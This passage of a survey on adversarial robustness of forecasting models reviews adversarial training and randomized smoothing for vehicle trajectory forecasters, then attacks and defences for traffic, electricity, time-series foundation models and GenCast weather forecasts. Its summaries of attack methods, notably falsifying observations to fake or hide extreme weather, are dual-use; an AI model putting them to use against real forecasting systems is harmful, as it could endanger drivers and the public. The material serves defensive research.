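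After training on ADE attacks, a version of SSAT without labels had a forward error of 1.49 metres under an attack not used in training, compared with 1.45 for full SSAT and 2.66 for standard adversarial training. Nearly all of SSAT's advantage over standard adversarial training on this attack therefore came from splitting up the latent space. The labels mattered more against ADE attacks, where the error was 3.48 metres without labels, 3.24 for full SSAT and 3.76 for standard adversarial training. Splitting up the latent space gives no protection without adversarial training, as the first row of the table shows.

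In these tests, an "unseen" attack differs from those used in training only in its goal. All three attacks use PGD with the same 1-metre bound, so a forecaster trained this way could still fail against a different search method or a different set of allowed changes.

### Training on drivable attacks

The changes an attack is allowed to make matter in training as well as in testing. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues used standard adversarial training to produce two versions of AgentFormer, one trained on Zhang's attack and the other on their own, which perturbs acceleration and curvature. The table shows how each version did against both attacks.

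| Trained on | ADE, Zhang's attack (m) | ADE, AdvDO (m) | Miss rate, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered histories | 2.34 | 3.39 | 28.2% |
| Zhang's attack | 2.72 | 2.81 | 37.8% |
| AdvDO | 2.42 | 2.54 | 35.1% |

Training on Zhang's attack made the forecaster worse against that same attack. In the RobustTraj experiments, naive adversarial training also did worse than no defence when the attack was mild. Training on AdvDO gave better results than training on Zhang's attack in every column of the results table, and Cao and colleagues conclude that realistic attacks are better for training.

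The reported 54% gain in robustness is the reduction in the error that the attack adds. The attack added 1.56 metres to the ordinary forecaster's average displacement error (ADE), and adversarial training removed 0.85 metres of that. Total ADE under attack fell by 25%, from 3.39 to 2.54 metres.

### What robustness costs

An adversarially trained forecaster does better when someone attacks and worse the rest of the time. If training adds c metres of clean error and removes g metres of error under attack, the average error falls only when the share of attacked histories is above

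c / (c + g)

The table applies this to the results above, always with a 1-metre bound.

| Training and forecaster | Attack in the test | c (m) | g (m) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTraj, AgentFormer | Coordinate attack | 0.09 | 5.71 | 1.6% |
| RobustTraj, AgentFormer | Zhang's attack | 0.09 | 1.13 | 7% |
| Naive, AgentFormer | Coordinate attack | 0.70 | 1.76 | 28% |
| Standard, LaneGCN | ADE attack | 0.24 | 1.38 | 15% |
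| SSAT, LaneGCN | ADE attack | 0.32 | 1.66 | 16% |

The same calculation with miss rates gives 48% for the AdvDO-trained model. Real attacks on self-driving cars are surely much rarer than any of these figures, so average error alone would not justify the training. But average error is a poor measure of danger, because an 8-metre error can cause a crash, while an extra 9 centimetres on every forecast may never change what the planner does. How much clean error is acceptable depends on how the planner uses the forecasts, and none of these studies measured how a robust forecaster affects driving when there is no attack.

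Adversarial training takes less computation for trajectory forecasters than for image models. Each RobustTraj update needs four passes through the network: two for the attack, one for the altered histories and one for the unaltered ones. This is roughly four times the work of ordinary training, before counting the generated drives. Cao and colleagues still found it demanding enough that they tested individual components only on mini-AgentFormer. SSAT has to search for an attack on every history, including those it then skips, and covering three attack goals took three training runs. If forward training also protects other forecasters against the other goals, one run may be enough.

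### Newer forecasters

AgentFormer dates from 2021 and LaneGCN from 2020, and nobody appears to have repeated RobustTraj or SSAT on a newer forecaster. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists three defences for trajectory forecasting, these two and one based on causal inference. It also says that most research assumes an attacker with full access to the model. In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues still described systematic defences as largely unexplored. That June, Zhang and colleagues argued in *TrajRS* that existing defences often fail against more sophisticated attacks.

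Recent comparisons have mostly tested forecasters with ordinary training. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues found that the training data may matter for robustness. Attacks raised the error of an AutoBot model trained only on German roundabouts from 1.65 to about 14.5 metres. On the same roundabouts, the error of a version trained on Argoverse 2, a larger and more varied dataset, rose from 5.00 to about 9.3 metres. Wayformer showed a similar pattern. However, the attacks were computed against the roundabout-trained versions, so the Argoverse versions faced attacks designed for another model. ADAPT, the most robust of the forecasters, did better with roundabout training both with and without an attack.

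In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three models on live data in an Audi Q8 test vehicle in Ingolstadt. The models predicted the car's own path over the next 20 time steps but did not control it. Without an attack, all three were almost equally accurate, with average and final errors below 0.08. One-step attacks raised the final error by 1.8 to 2.9 metres, and ten-step PGD attacks often raised it by more than 5 metres and once by nearly 8.

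These attacks could make large changes to the scene, because each of the 97 input numbers could change by 0.05, whatever its unit. That is only 5 centimetres for a distance in metres, but for lane curvature, if measured per metre, it is enough to turn a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius. The attacks could also alter the numbers that indicate whether a neighbouring vehicle exists.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applied adversarial training to UniAD, a larger driving system that plans a path from camera images and forecasts the motion of other vehicles as an intermediate step. In one illustrated scene, a PGD attack made UniAD predict that many parked vehicles were moving, and its planned path hit one of them. After adversarial training, the forecasts under attack stayed close to the normal ones and the planned path stayed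 on the road. This is a single example, and UniAD works out the motion of other vehicles from images, so it provides little evidence about robustness to altered histories.

### Why these results do not give a ranking

The results under attack for RobustTraj (2.86 metres), SSAT (3.51) and AdvDO (2.54) can't be compared directly because the tests differed. The attack on RobustTraj had no limit on speed or acceleration, while AdvDO's allowed only drivable paths. SSAT's figure is for three seconds of driving on Argoverse, and the other two are for six seconds on nuScenes.

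Even results for the same forecaster and attack can differ. Cao and colleagues report that Zhang's attack raised the ADE of an ordinary AgentFormer to 3.34 metres on nuScenes. *AdvDO*, also by Cao and colleagues, reports 2.34 metres for what seems to be the same attack, from nearly the same clean error. The search settings may have differed. The 1-metre gap is larger than the difference between most of the defences in this section.

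A forecaster's measured performance also depends partly on chance. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues trained each of four forecasters nine times on different splits of Argoverse 2. AutoBot's results varied widely between runs, while Wayformer's varied very little, so comparing one run of each could be misleading. The adversarial training studies generally report one figure per method, and some of their conclusions depend on differences of a tenth of a metre.

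Schumann and colleagues pointed out that the recorded future may also no longer fit the altered history. This probably inflates the measured error more when an attack has looser limits.

A fair comparison would train the same forecaster several times with each method, then test every trained version against all the attacks. The software released with *STEP* already includes AgentFormer, Trajectron++ and attacks on both positions and controls. However, it alters the data before training begins, so it would have to be extended to compute new attacks during training.

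## Randomized smoothing and guaranteed error bounds

Adversarially trained forecasters come with test results but no proof, so a stronger attack may still find a worse history. The main rival method, randomized smoothing, can come with a proof. It adds random noise to the history many times, runs the forecaster on each noisy copy and averages the forecasts:

g(X) = E[ f(X + ε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

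Here f is the original forecaster, g is the smoothed one, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. In practice, a program averages a finite number of noisy copies. (Smoothing the recorded path itself is a different defence.)

Averaging over noise helps when the forecaster f reacts erratically, so that most histories close to a harmful one are harmless. It does not help a forecaster that is equally sensitive everywhere. For example, the forecaster that repeats the last observed step is linear, so the noise averages out and the smoothed forecaster g equals f.

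### Guarantees for labels and for positions

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for classifiers. A smoothed classifier returns the label that f most often gives to the noisy copies. If that label has probability p, a perturbation of length r leaves it with a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The length is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. The label therefore cannot change while r is below σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, if a classifier labels 90% of noisy histories "turning left" with σ = 0.2 metres, no change shorter than 0.26 metres can alter the smoothed label.

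A forecast position nearly always moves a little when the history changes, so a guarantee for forecasts has to limit how far it moves. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, state this for a single output number: for every δ of length at most r, |g(X + δ) − g(X)| ≤ e. Their simplest result gives the radius

r = σ √ln(1 + e²/C)

where C is the variance of the outputs over the noisy copies. If σ is 0.2 metres and the outputs have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the smoothed output moves by at most 1 metre for any change up to 0.17 metres long. Allowing it to move by 2 metres extends the radius only to 0.25 metres.

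C must be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Zhang and Frank also use the gradient of g to get larger radii. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated digit, PGD needed perturbations about 3.4 times the guaranteed radius to break the limit. It succeeded inside that radius in 2 of 100 cases, which the researchers attribute to sampling error.

These guarantees concern stability, and a stable forecast can still be wrong, for example when the driver really has sped up. Conformal prediction also produces regions with a guarantee, but those regions are designed to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability.

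### Center smoothing for other structured outputs

Averages make little sense for outputs such as sets of boxes. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) therefore requires only a distance between outputs that satisfies the triangle inequality. The method finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and returns its centre.

To prove the bound, suppose a ball of radius R around the original output still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed change to the input. The output for the changed input is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them, so that ball's radius is at most R. The two balls together hold more than 100% of the probability, so they must overlap, and their centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so the program returns the sampled output with the smallest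 median distance to the others, which loosens the bound to 3R.

Kumar and Goldstein guaranteed with 99% confidence that, on a typical image, a face detector's box would overlap the smoothed box for the original image by at least 80% under image perturbations of length up to 0.5. Certifying each image took one to three minutes. For segmentation, the method can bound the change in the whole label map. An earlier approach certified each pixel separately, and the accumulated uncertainty often left some pixels of large images without a certified label.

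The experiments on center smoothing did not include trajectory forecasters, but the average displacement error (ADE) between two paths also satisfies the triangle inequality, which the method's guarantee relies on. Suppose a car at a junction may turn either way, and 60% of the noisy forecasts turn left. The smallest ball containing half of the forecasts holds only left turns, so center smoothing returns a left turn. But to cover input changes of length σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the ball around that forecast has to contain 84% of the noisy forecasts. It then has to include right turns 20 metres away, which makes the guarantee useless. The bound stays small only for input changes up to about a quarter of σ.

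### Guaranteed bounds for pedestrian forecasts

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, introduced randomized smoothing to trajectory forecasting. They compared averaging with taking the median of each predicted coordinate. For every change of length at most R, the median stays between two percentiles of the original noisy forecasts:

q at Φ(−R/σ) ≤ smoothed forecast ≤ q at Φ(R/σ)

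With R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 metres, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Averaging needs bounded outputs, so the researchers clipped predictions to the range seen in the training data. The median needs no clipping and gave considerably tighter bounds, probably because outliers affect it less.

The experiments used nine observed positions to predict 4.8 seconds ahead, with R = 0.1 metres and 100 noisy copies. The last column below gives the largest final error possible within the bounds, averaged over the test cases.

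| Forecaster | FDE, original (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Guaranteed worst FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

EqMotion was the most accurate, but D-Pool had the lowest guaranteed error. At a clean FDE of 1.13 metres, the box around EqMotion's final position had a half-diagonal of 0.99 metres. For the forecaster that repeats the last step, the same calculation gives 2.5 metres for any σ. Part of EqMotion's advantage comes from a diffusion model that denoises each copy before forecasting. At an FDE of 1.2 metres, this denoiser reduced the half-diagonal from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

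The guarantee covers only small changes to the input. A change with a Euclidean norm of 0.1 metres, spread evenly over nine positions, moves each one by 3.3 centimetres. Even so, EqMotion's bounds contained at least one neighbouring pedestrian in 57% of cases, while the smoothed forecast itself led to a collision in 10.6%. A planner that avoided everything within the bounds would often have to stop or swerve unnecessarily.

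The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports an attack on the original EqMotion using changes of the same length. The attack raised its FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, compared with a guaranteed worst case of 1.87 metres for the smoothed version. The bound is therefore not extremely loose, but the comparison can't show that smoothing lowered the real worst case.

The program used by Bahari and colleagues also departs from the theorem by taking the percentiles directly from the 100 noisy forecasts, with no allowance for sampling error. The share of all noisy forecasts below an estimated 69th percentile can easily differ from 69% by five percentage points, so the reported bounds are estimates of the guaranteed ones.

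#### The best forecast and all forecasts

For forecasters that predict several futures, Bahari and colleagues bound each future separately and report the one with the lowest guaranteed final error. With 20 futures, EqMotion had a bound half-diagonal of 0.64 metres and a guaranteed final error of 1.38 metres. Choosing that future requires knowing the true path, so a planner could not do it on the road.

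In TrajRS, Zhang and colleagues also cover the other predicted futures. They turn forecasting into a yes-or-no test of whether the forecast stays within a safety threshold s of the recorded future. If a share p of the noisy histories passes, the classifier formula gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). In the best-forecast version of the test, a noisy history passes if the closest of 20 futures has an ADE of at most s. In the all-forecasts version, at least 99% of the futures drawn from that history must meet the threshold.

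The table gives the radii for all forecasts on one pedestrian's history, with σ = 0.3 metres. A dash means the method could not give a guarantee.

| Threshold s (m) | MemoNet (m) | AgentFormer (m) | MID (m) | Trajectron++ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The repeated 0.73 is the highest radius that 1,000 noisy histories can establish at this noise level. The thresholds are lenient, so the improvement over the 0.1 metres in the earlier work is less impressive than it looks. If a pedestrian walks at 0.75 metres per second, a forecast that they will stand still for 4.8 seconds has an ADE of 1.95 metres and passes even at s = 2.

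The proof covers the yes-or-no answer. After any covered change, at least half of the noisy histories would still pass, but this does not directly bound the path the program returns. The test also needs the recorded future, so it can certify a forecaster on past data but cannot supply a safety region while a car is driving.

Smoothing sometimes improved the clean accuracy of the best forecast. AgentFormer's best-of-20 ADE fell from 0.28 to 0.14 metres at σ = 0.1, but rose to 0.41 metres at σ = 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clustering causes such gains. The program groups the forecasts from 10,000 noisy histories into 20 clusters and scores one representative of each, while the original model draws only 20 forecasts. Clustering an equally large sample of forecasts from the unaltered history would show how much the noise contributes.

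### Noise on positions and noise on controls

Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing against attacks that a vehicle could physically drive, but did not compute guarantees. They added noise either to the recorded positions or to the acceleration and curvature that produce them. At ten positions per second, independent position noise of 25 centimetres typically implies accelerations of about 60 m/s². For a history of ten positions, the matching acceleration noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 m/s², so the noisy histories still resemble driving.

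The researchers averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the input. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres, for noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 metres, on rounD (the German roundabout recordings) and L-GAP (the simulated left turns). "In use" means that the forecaster's training was unchanged.

| Forecaster and data | Noise | No attack | Shifts up to 0.25 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
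|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| | Positions, in use | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| | Controls, in use | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| | Controls, in training and use | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | Positions, in use | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| | Controls, in use | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
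| | Positions, in use | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| | Controls, in use | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |

The largest gain was for Trajectron++ on rounD. Adding control noise during both training and use cut its error under the smaller attack by 90% but more than tripled its clean error. By the earlier break-even calculation, this lowers average error only if more than about 5% of histories are under attack. On L-GAP, Trajectron++ kept its clean accuracy, but its error fell by only 4% under the smaller attack and 2% under the larger one.

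The paper's summary, that smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings", therefore fits three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where robustness improved most, even the most accurate smoothed version had a clean error of 0.300 metres, up from 0.116. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their discussion, but in their conclusion they again describe the loss as marginal at most. ADAPT with control noise supports their claim better, since it became more robust on both datasets with no loss of clean accuracy.

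The choice of noise strongly affects accuracy. Position noise nearly tripled ADAPT's clean error on rounD. Control noise with σ = 1 metre, applied only at inference, raised Trajectron++'s error under the smaller attack to 10.6 metres, about twice its error without smoothing.

The researchers did not test a forecaster that trained on noisy histories but made ordinary forecasts without averaging, so much of the 90% reduction may come from the training. They also do not say whether the attack took the averaging into account. An attacker who computed gradients through all 20 noisy copies might do more damage.

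### Averaging a left turn and a right turn

At a junction, averaging predicted left and right turns can produce a path into the kerb that no driver would take. This average may barely move under attack, so it can still have a tight guaranteed bound on how far an attack can shift it. Taking the median of each coordinate avoids this path if one turn has a clear majority of the predictions, but it drops the other turn.

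*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that averages forecasts of different turns separately. It groups the noisy forecasts into clusters, discards extreme values within each cluster and averages the rest. It then returns one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the forecasts. The method guarantees a minimum probability that the result falls inside a union of boxes, one for each manoeuvre.

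The test used 200 L-GAP histories in which a driver either turns left in front of the self-driving car or waits. The self-driving car went ahead if the forecaster gave more than a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. A decision was risky if the car went ahead and the other driver turned. Plain averaging led to risky decisions in 7.5% of cases, averaging after discarding outliers in 16.5%, and clustering in 2.5%. Clustering produced fewer near-certain forecasts, which made the car more cautious. The car presumably also waited more often when it could safely have gone.

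The danger is clearer in a test where a simulated quadrotor drone could fly through either of two gaps between obstacles. In one set of 100 flights, it crashed 36 times with its original controller and 41 times with ordinary smoothing, which steered it between the gaps. With clustering, it crashed 10 times.

Even with clustering, an attack can move probability from the left-turn box to the right-turn box without leaving the union of the boxes. Separate bounds for each box limit this, but the overall guarantee can become looser as the number of clusters grows. The boxes also must not overlap, so the method suits clearly different manoeuvres better than gradual variations in speed.

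### Comparing and combining the two defences

Nobody appears to have compared randomized smoothing and adversarial training on the same trajectory forecaster under the same attacks. Schumann and colleagues included no adversarially trained model, and Zhang and colleagues compared their guarantees only with attacks on unsmoothed forecasters. The results for RobustTraj and SSAT come from other datasets and attacks, so they can't substitute for that comparison.

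The proofs also cover a different set of changes, limited by their combined length. Shifting both coordinates of four positions by half a metre gives a combined length of 1.41 metres, about twice the largest radius in the table for all forecasts and 14 times the radius that Bahari and colleagues used. Adversarial training can use shifts this large, but without a guarantee.

Smoothing can work without retraining, but it adds computation to every forecast. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. This is less of a problem for small forecasters. On one graphics card, 100 noisy copies raised EqMotion's running time only from 0.07 to 0.1 seconds, because the copies can run in parallel. Estimating a guarantee from 10,000 copies would take far longer.

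Adversarial training and randomized smoothing can be combined. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes classifiers that used adversarial training within Gaussian smoothing and achieved the best guaranteed radii at the time. The same approach should suit forecasters, since a model whose forecasts vary less across noisy histories gets tighter bounds, but no published study appears to have tested it on them. With 20 noisy copies of each history and two attack steps, finding each perturbation would take 40 passes through the forecaster, compared with two in RobustTraj. The attack would also need to treat different manoeuvres separately, or training would reward forecasts whose average is accurate even if no single forecast is.

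## Adversarial training for traffic, demand and weather forecasts

Forecasts of electricity use, road traffic and weather are also structured outputs. An attack on such a forecast usually falsifies a measurement, such as a household's electricity meter reading, without changing how much electricity the household goes on to use. The recorded future Y is therefore still the right training target, as it is when a car's tracking software makes an error. But random sampling, weak attacks and unstable training cause problems here too.

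### Attacks on forecasters that sample one step at a time

A probabilistic autoregressive forecaster predicts a series one step at a time. At each step, its network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The forecaster draws a value from this distribution and uses it as input for the next step. Each run produces one possible future, so repeating the process many times approximates the distribution over futures.

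Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attacked such forecasters by pushing a chosen statistic χ of the forecast, such as consumption in one particular hour, towards a target t:

minimize over δ:  ‖δ‖ + c · distance( E[χ(Ŷ)], t )

Here Ŷ is a sampled future, and c sets how much the target matters compared with keeping the change small. The size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes, so changing only one value by 10% gives a size of 0.1.

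The attack requires the gradient of an average over random futures. The researchers computed it by writing each draw as y = μ + ση, where η is standard normal noise. With η held fixed, every sampled future is a differentiable function of the history. They also tried weighting each future by the gradient of its log-probability, which is noisier. When they used changes of size 0.1 to try to reverse buy and sell decisions on stocks, the fixed-noise method succeeded in 16% more cases. It probably suits these forecasters because a normal distribution shifts smoothly, whereas a forecast of a car's path may jump from a left turn to a right one.

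On electricity data, the forecaster used a week of hourly readings to predict the next day. Attacks of size 1.0 lowered the prediction for the chosen hour by at least 20% in 70% of cases. Attacks of this size are fairly large, equivalent to changing each of the 168 readings by 7.7%. Stock forecasts were more fragile, and changes of size 0.016, equivalent to altering 100 prices by 0.16% each, were enough to make a trading strategy lose money.

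### Robustness of a whole distribution

An attack can make a forecast less certain without moving its average. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, therefore defined robustness by comparing whole distributions. They used the Wasserstein distance

W₁ = ∫ | F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u) | du, for u from 0 to 1

where F⁻¹(u) and G⁻¹(u) are the values below which a share u of each distribution lies. The distance is the average gap between matching quantiles. If an attack moves a normal forecast's mean from 100 to 110 kilowatts, W₁ is 10. If it leaves the mean at 100 but doubles the standard deviation from 10 to 20, W₁ is about 8. A forecaster is robust at a given history if every change smaller than η moves its distribution by less than ε at every predicted step.

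The definition also requires that when a new observation arrives, the forecasts for the remaining steps stay close to the earlier ones. Yoon and colleagues tested this by multiplying the new observation by factors between 0.1 and 10. Stability is desirable if a meter has failed, but if a factory really has started using ten times as much power, the forecast should change, as it should for a car that really has sped up.

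The researchers tested randomized smoothing and training on series with random noise added, but not adversarial training. Training with noise tended to reduce errors considerably at every attack strength. To their surprise, it also tended to improve accuracy on unaltered series. Smoothing helped mainly against moderate and strong attacks, and sometimes slightly increased the error under weak ones.

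### Spoiling one series by altering others

Many forecasting models predict several related series together, so an attacker may be able to spoil the forecast for one series by altering only the others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* on DeepVAR, a probabilistic model, with ten series at a time. The attacker could alter at most κ series and could not alter the target.

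Their simpler attack runs PGD on all the series, keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest total changes, and restores the rest. Because PGD finds the changes together, those that remain may not work once most of the others are removed. Their other attack trains a generator with parameters φ that uses the history to produce random changes and randomly choose which series to alter. The expected number of altered series is at most κ.

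The generator also supplies the attacks for their defence, called mini-max, which repeats two steps:

1. With the forecaster fixed, update φ to raise the expected squared error of forecasts from altered histories.
2. With φ fixed, update the forecaster's parameters θ to raise the log-probability it gives to the recorded future after an altered history.

This is adversarial training in which one generator learns to attack every history, whereas PGD starts from scratch on each batch. The generator keeps adapting to the forecaster, so their training could cycle without converging, as a GAN's can. An advantage is that the generator computes δ from the history alone, so Y can't leak directly into the altered history.

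The table shows results on electricity data under the generator's attack. The score is the weighted quantile loss, which measures how poorly the predicted quantiles fit the actual value, so lower is better.

| Series altered (κ) | No defence | Noise in training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
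| 5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that mini-max matches the other defences when the attacker alters few series and beats them when the attacker alters many. The table only partly supports this, because the mini-max forecaster did worse than the undefended one when the attacker altered one or three series.

The mini-max forecaster's loss also fell from 0.81 to 0.53 when the attacker could alter five series instead of three. The worst-case loss can't fall when the attacker can alter more series, because the three-series attack is still allowed. The forecaster's true worst-case loss for attacks on five or nine series (κ = 5 and κ = 9) is therefore at least 0.81, which removes most of its apparent advantage. The attack seems to have missed the most harmful histories, much as the naive attack does on trajectory forecasters.

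The results on road-traffic data are more convincing. Under the strongest version of the simpler attack, the mini-max forecaster's loss rose only from 0.18 to 0.20, while the undefended forecaster's doubled from 0.23 to 0.46.

On both datasets, every defence also lowered the loss on unaltered series. Usually the opposite happens with images and trajectories, where making a model more robust lowers its accuracy. The undefended forecaster may have overfitted, in which case almost any variation in the training data would help. On the traffic data, random noise reduced this loss from 0.23 to 0.16, a larger improvement than mini-max achieved.

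### Choosing which traffic sensors to attack

A traffic forecaster receives recent readings from many roadside sensors, along with a graph of how they are connected, and predicts the next readings for the whole network. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, considered an attacker who can falsify a limited share of the sensors:

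X′ = X + Δ · I

The matrix Δ holds the changes, which are limited in size. The diagonal matrix I has a 1 for each attacked sensor and a 0 for each of the others. The inner maximization is over both Δ and I. Gradient steps can find Δ, but there are about 10⁴¹ possible choices of I when 30 of 300 sensors are attacked.

Always attacking the sensors with the most connections, or those that rank highest on another measure of importance, gave less protection than drawing new sensors at random during training. When 80% of the sensors were attacked at each step, the training loss was unstable and the forecaster overfitted. Training was steadier with 10%, and the forecaster did better under attacks of the same strength.

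The researchers suggest that the forecaster in the 80% case became too specialized to the attacked sensors. This explanation is odd, because the program chose new sensors at every step. Perhaps the forecaster learns to check a false reading against neighbouring sensors, which is possible when 10% are false but not when 80% are. The unaltered sensors may also stabilize training, as the clean histories in RobustTraj are meant to.

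Their method, reinforced dynamic adversarial training, replaces random selection with a policy network. The policy picks sensors one at a time, taking its earlier picks into account:

p(Ω | s) = Π p( ω_k | s, ω_1, …, ω_{k−1} )

where s is the recent traffic, ω_k the k-th sensor picked and Ω the whole selection. Reinforcement learning rewards selections that lead to a high forecasting loss. As the forecaster becomes more robust, even good selections produce lower losses, so the researchers balance the reward to keep the policy's training stable.

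Constantly changing the sensors also makes the forecaster lose its robustness to stronger attacks, a problem Liu and colleagues call forgetting. They counter it with self-distillation, an extra training term that teaches the current forecaster to learn from an earlier version of itself that had already faced attacks. The forecaster may also learn the earlier version's mistakes. They report that the complete method outperformed the other defences they tried on two real traffic datasets.

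### Pretrained time-series models

Some recent models are trained on large collections of time series from many fields and then forecast new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including electricity use, solar power, weather and sales. The models received 128 past values as input. The attacker could change the latest quarter, half or three quarters of these values, or all of them. Each value could change by up to ε times the variance of the series, with ε between 0.25 and 1.

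Using the variance to set the limit is questionable because the variance depends on the units. A series with a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts has a variance of 4, so at ε = 1 each value may move by two standard deviations. If the same series is measured in megawatts, the limit is only 0.002 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1, the largest attacks can move every value by a full standard deviation, which is a large change.

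The table gives the increase in error relative to the error without an attack, averaged over attack sizes. Each range covers the eight datasets. SimBA is a random search that needs only the model's outputs.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1,459% to 4,879% | 96% to 399% |
| TimeMoE | 4% to 81% | 37% to 160% |
| UniTS | 6% to 146% | −1% to 23% |
| Moirai | 31% to 163% | 6% to 72% |
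| Chronos | – | 5% to 111% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 52% to 250% |

TimeMoE looks fairly robust under PGD, but SimBA did more damage to it on all eight datasets. SimBA's random search should not beat PGD, which uses gradients, so the cause is probably gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's routing of inputs between subnetworks disrupts the gradients. The evidence that UniTS is robust is stronger, because it held up fairly well under both attacks.

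The most recent values were the most vulnerable, and a car's last observed positions probably would be too. A longer history made the models more accurate on unaltered series but gave the attacker more values to change. When PGD could alter half of the values, extending the history from 128 to 512 values increased the error more than sevenfold.

As of December 2025, the study had tested no defences and left adversarial training to future work. Because these models forecast new series without retraining, adversarial training would probably have to happen during pretraining, which takes a lot of compute.

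In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who sees the data only as it arrives. They attacked a small network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead. Altering fewer than 10% of the time steps multiplied the network's error by up to 2.42.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the method as attacking when the forecaster is most confident, but the attack starts when the forecaster's prediction interval is unusually wide, which normally means it is least confident. The reported error covers only the attacked steps, which are probably harder to predict even without an attack, so part of the increase may come from how the steps were selected. The team did not test an adversarially trained forecaster, though they cite an earlier study by Krishan and colleagues that evaluated adversarial training for time-series forecasting against gradient attacks.

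### Faking and hiding extreme weather

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, Google's diffusion model for weather forecasting. In the version it attacks, each state of the atmosphere consists of more than 5 million values on a grid of 65,160 points. GenCast uses the two latest states to predict the next one, 12 hours later, in 40 denoising steps, then feeds the result back in. A two-day forecast takes four rounds, or 160 steps, which is too many to compute gradients through.

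The researchers approximated each round with two denoising steps, one starting at a high noise level and one at a lower level, which reduces the two-day forecast to eight steps. The attack repeats the calculation 50 times with new random noise each time, so the perturbation does not depend on a single noise sample.

For each variable, such as temperature, the changes must average zero over the globe and have a standard deviation of at most ε. The change at a single point can be much larger than ε. If the attack altered only 100 of the 65,160 points, each could change by about 25 times ε.

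Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 populous places at random and tried to create false forecasts of extreme weather there. A noise increase of about 0.08%, relative to the normal error in the input, was enough on average for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the maximum of 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the predicted wind speed, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 millimetres to the rainfall over 12 hours. (The paper's summary refers to changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages in the experiments describe the size of the noise. The attack can change every value on the grid.)

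The attack could also hide real events from the forecast. It removed the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. It hid the European heat wave of 2006 less convincingly, because the altered forecast gave summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

The attack's success depends heavily on how well it imitates the sampling process. Two earlier attacks that use a single noise level, including Diffusion Policy Attacker, never produced extreme wind or rain within the noise limit. When the researchers replaced their own approximation with a single noise level, the effect on rainfall fell to 34% of its original size.

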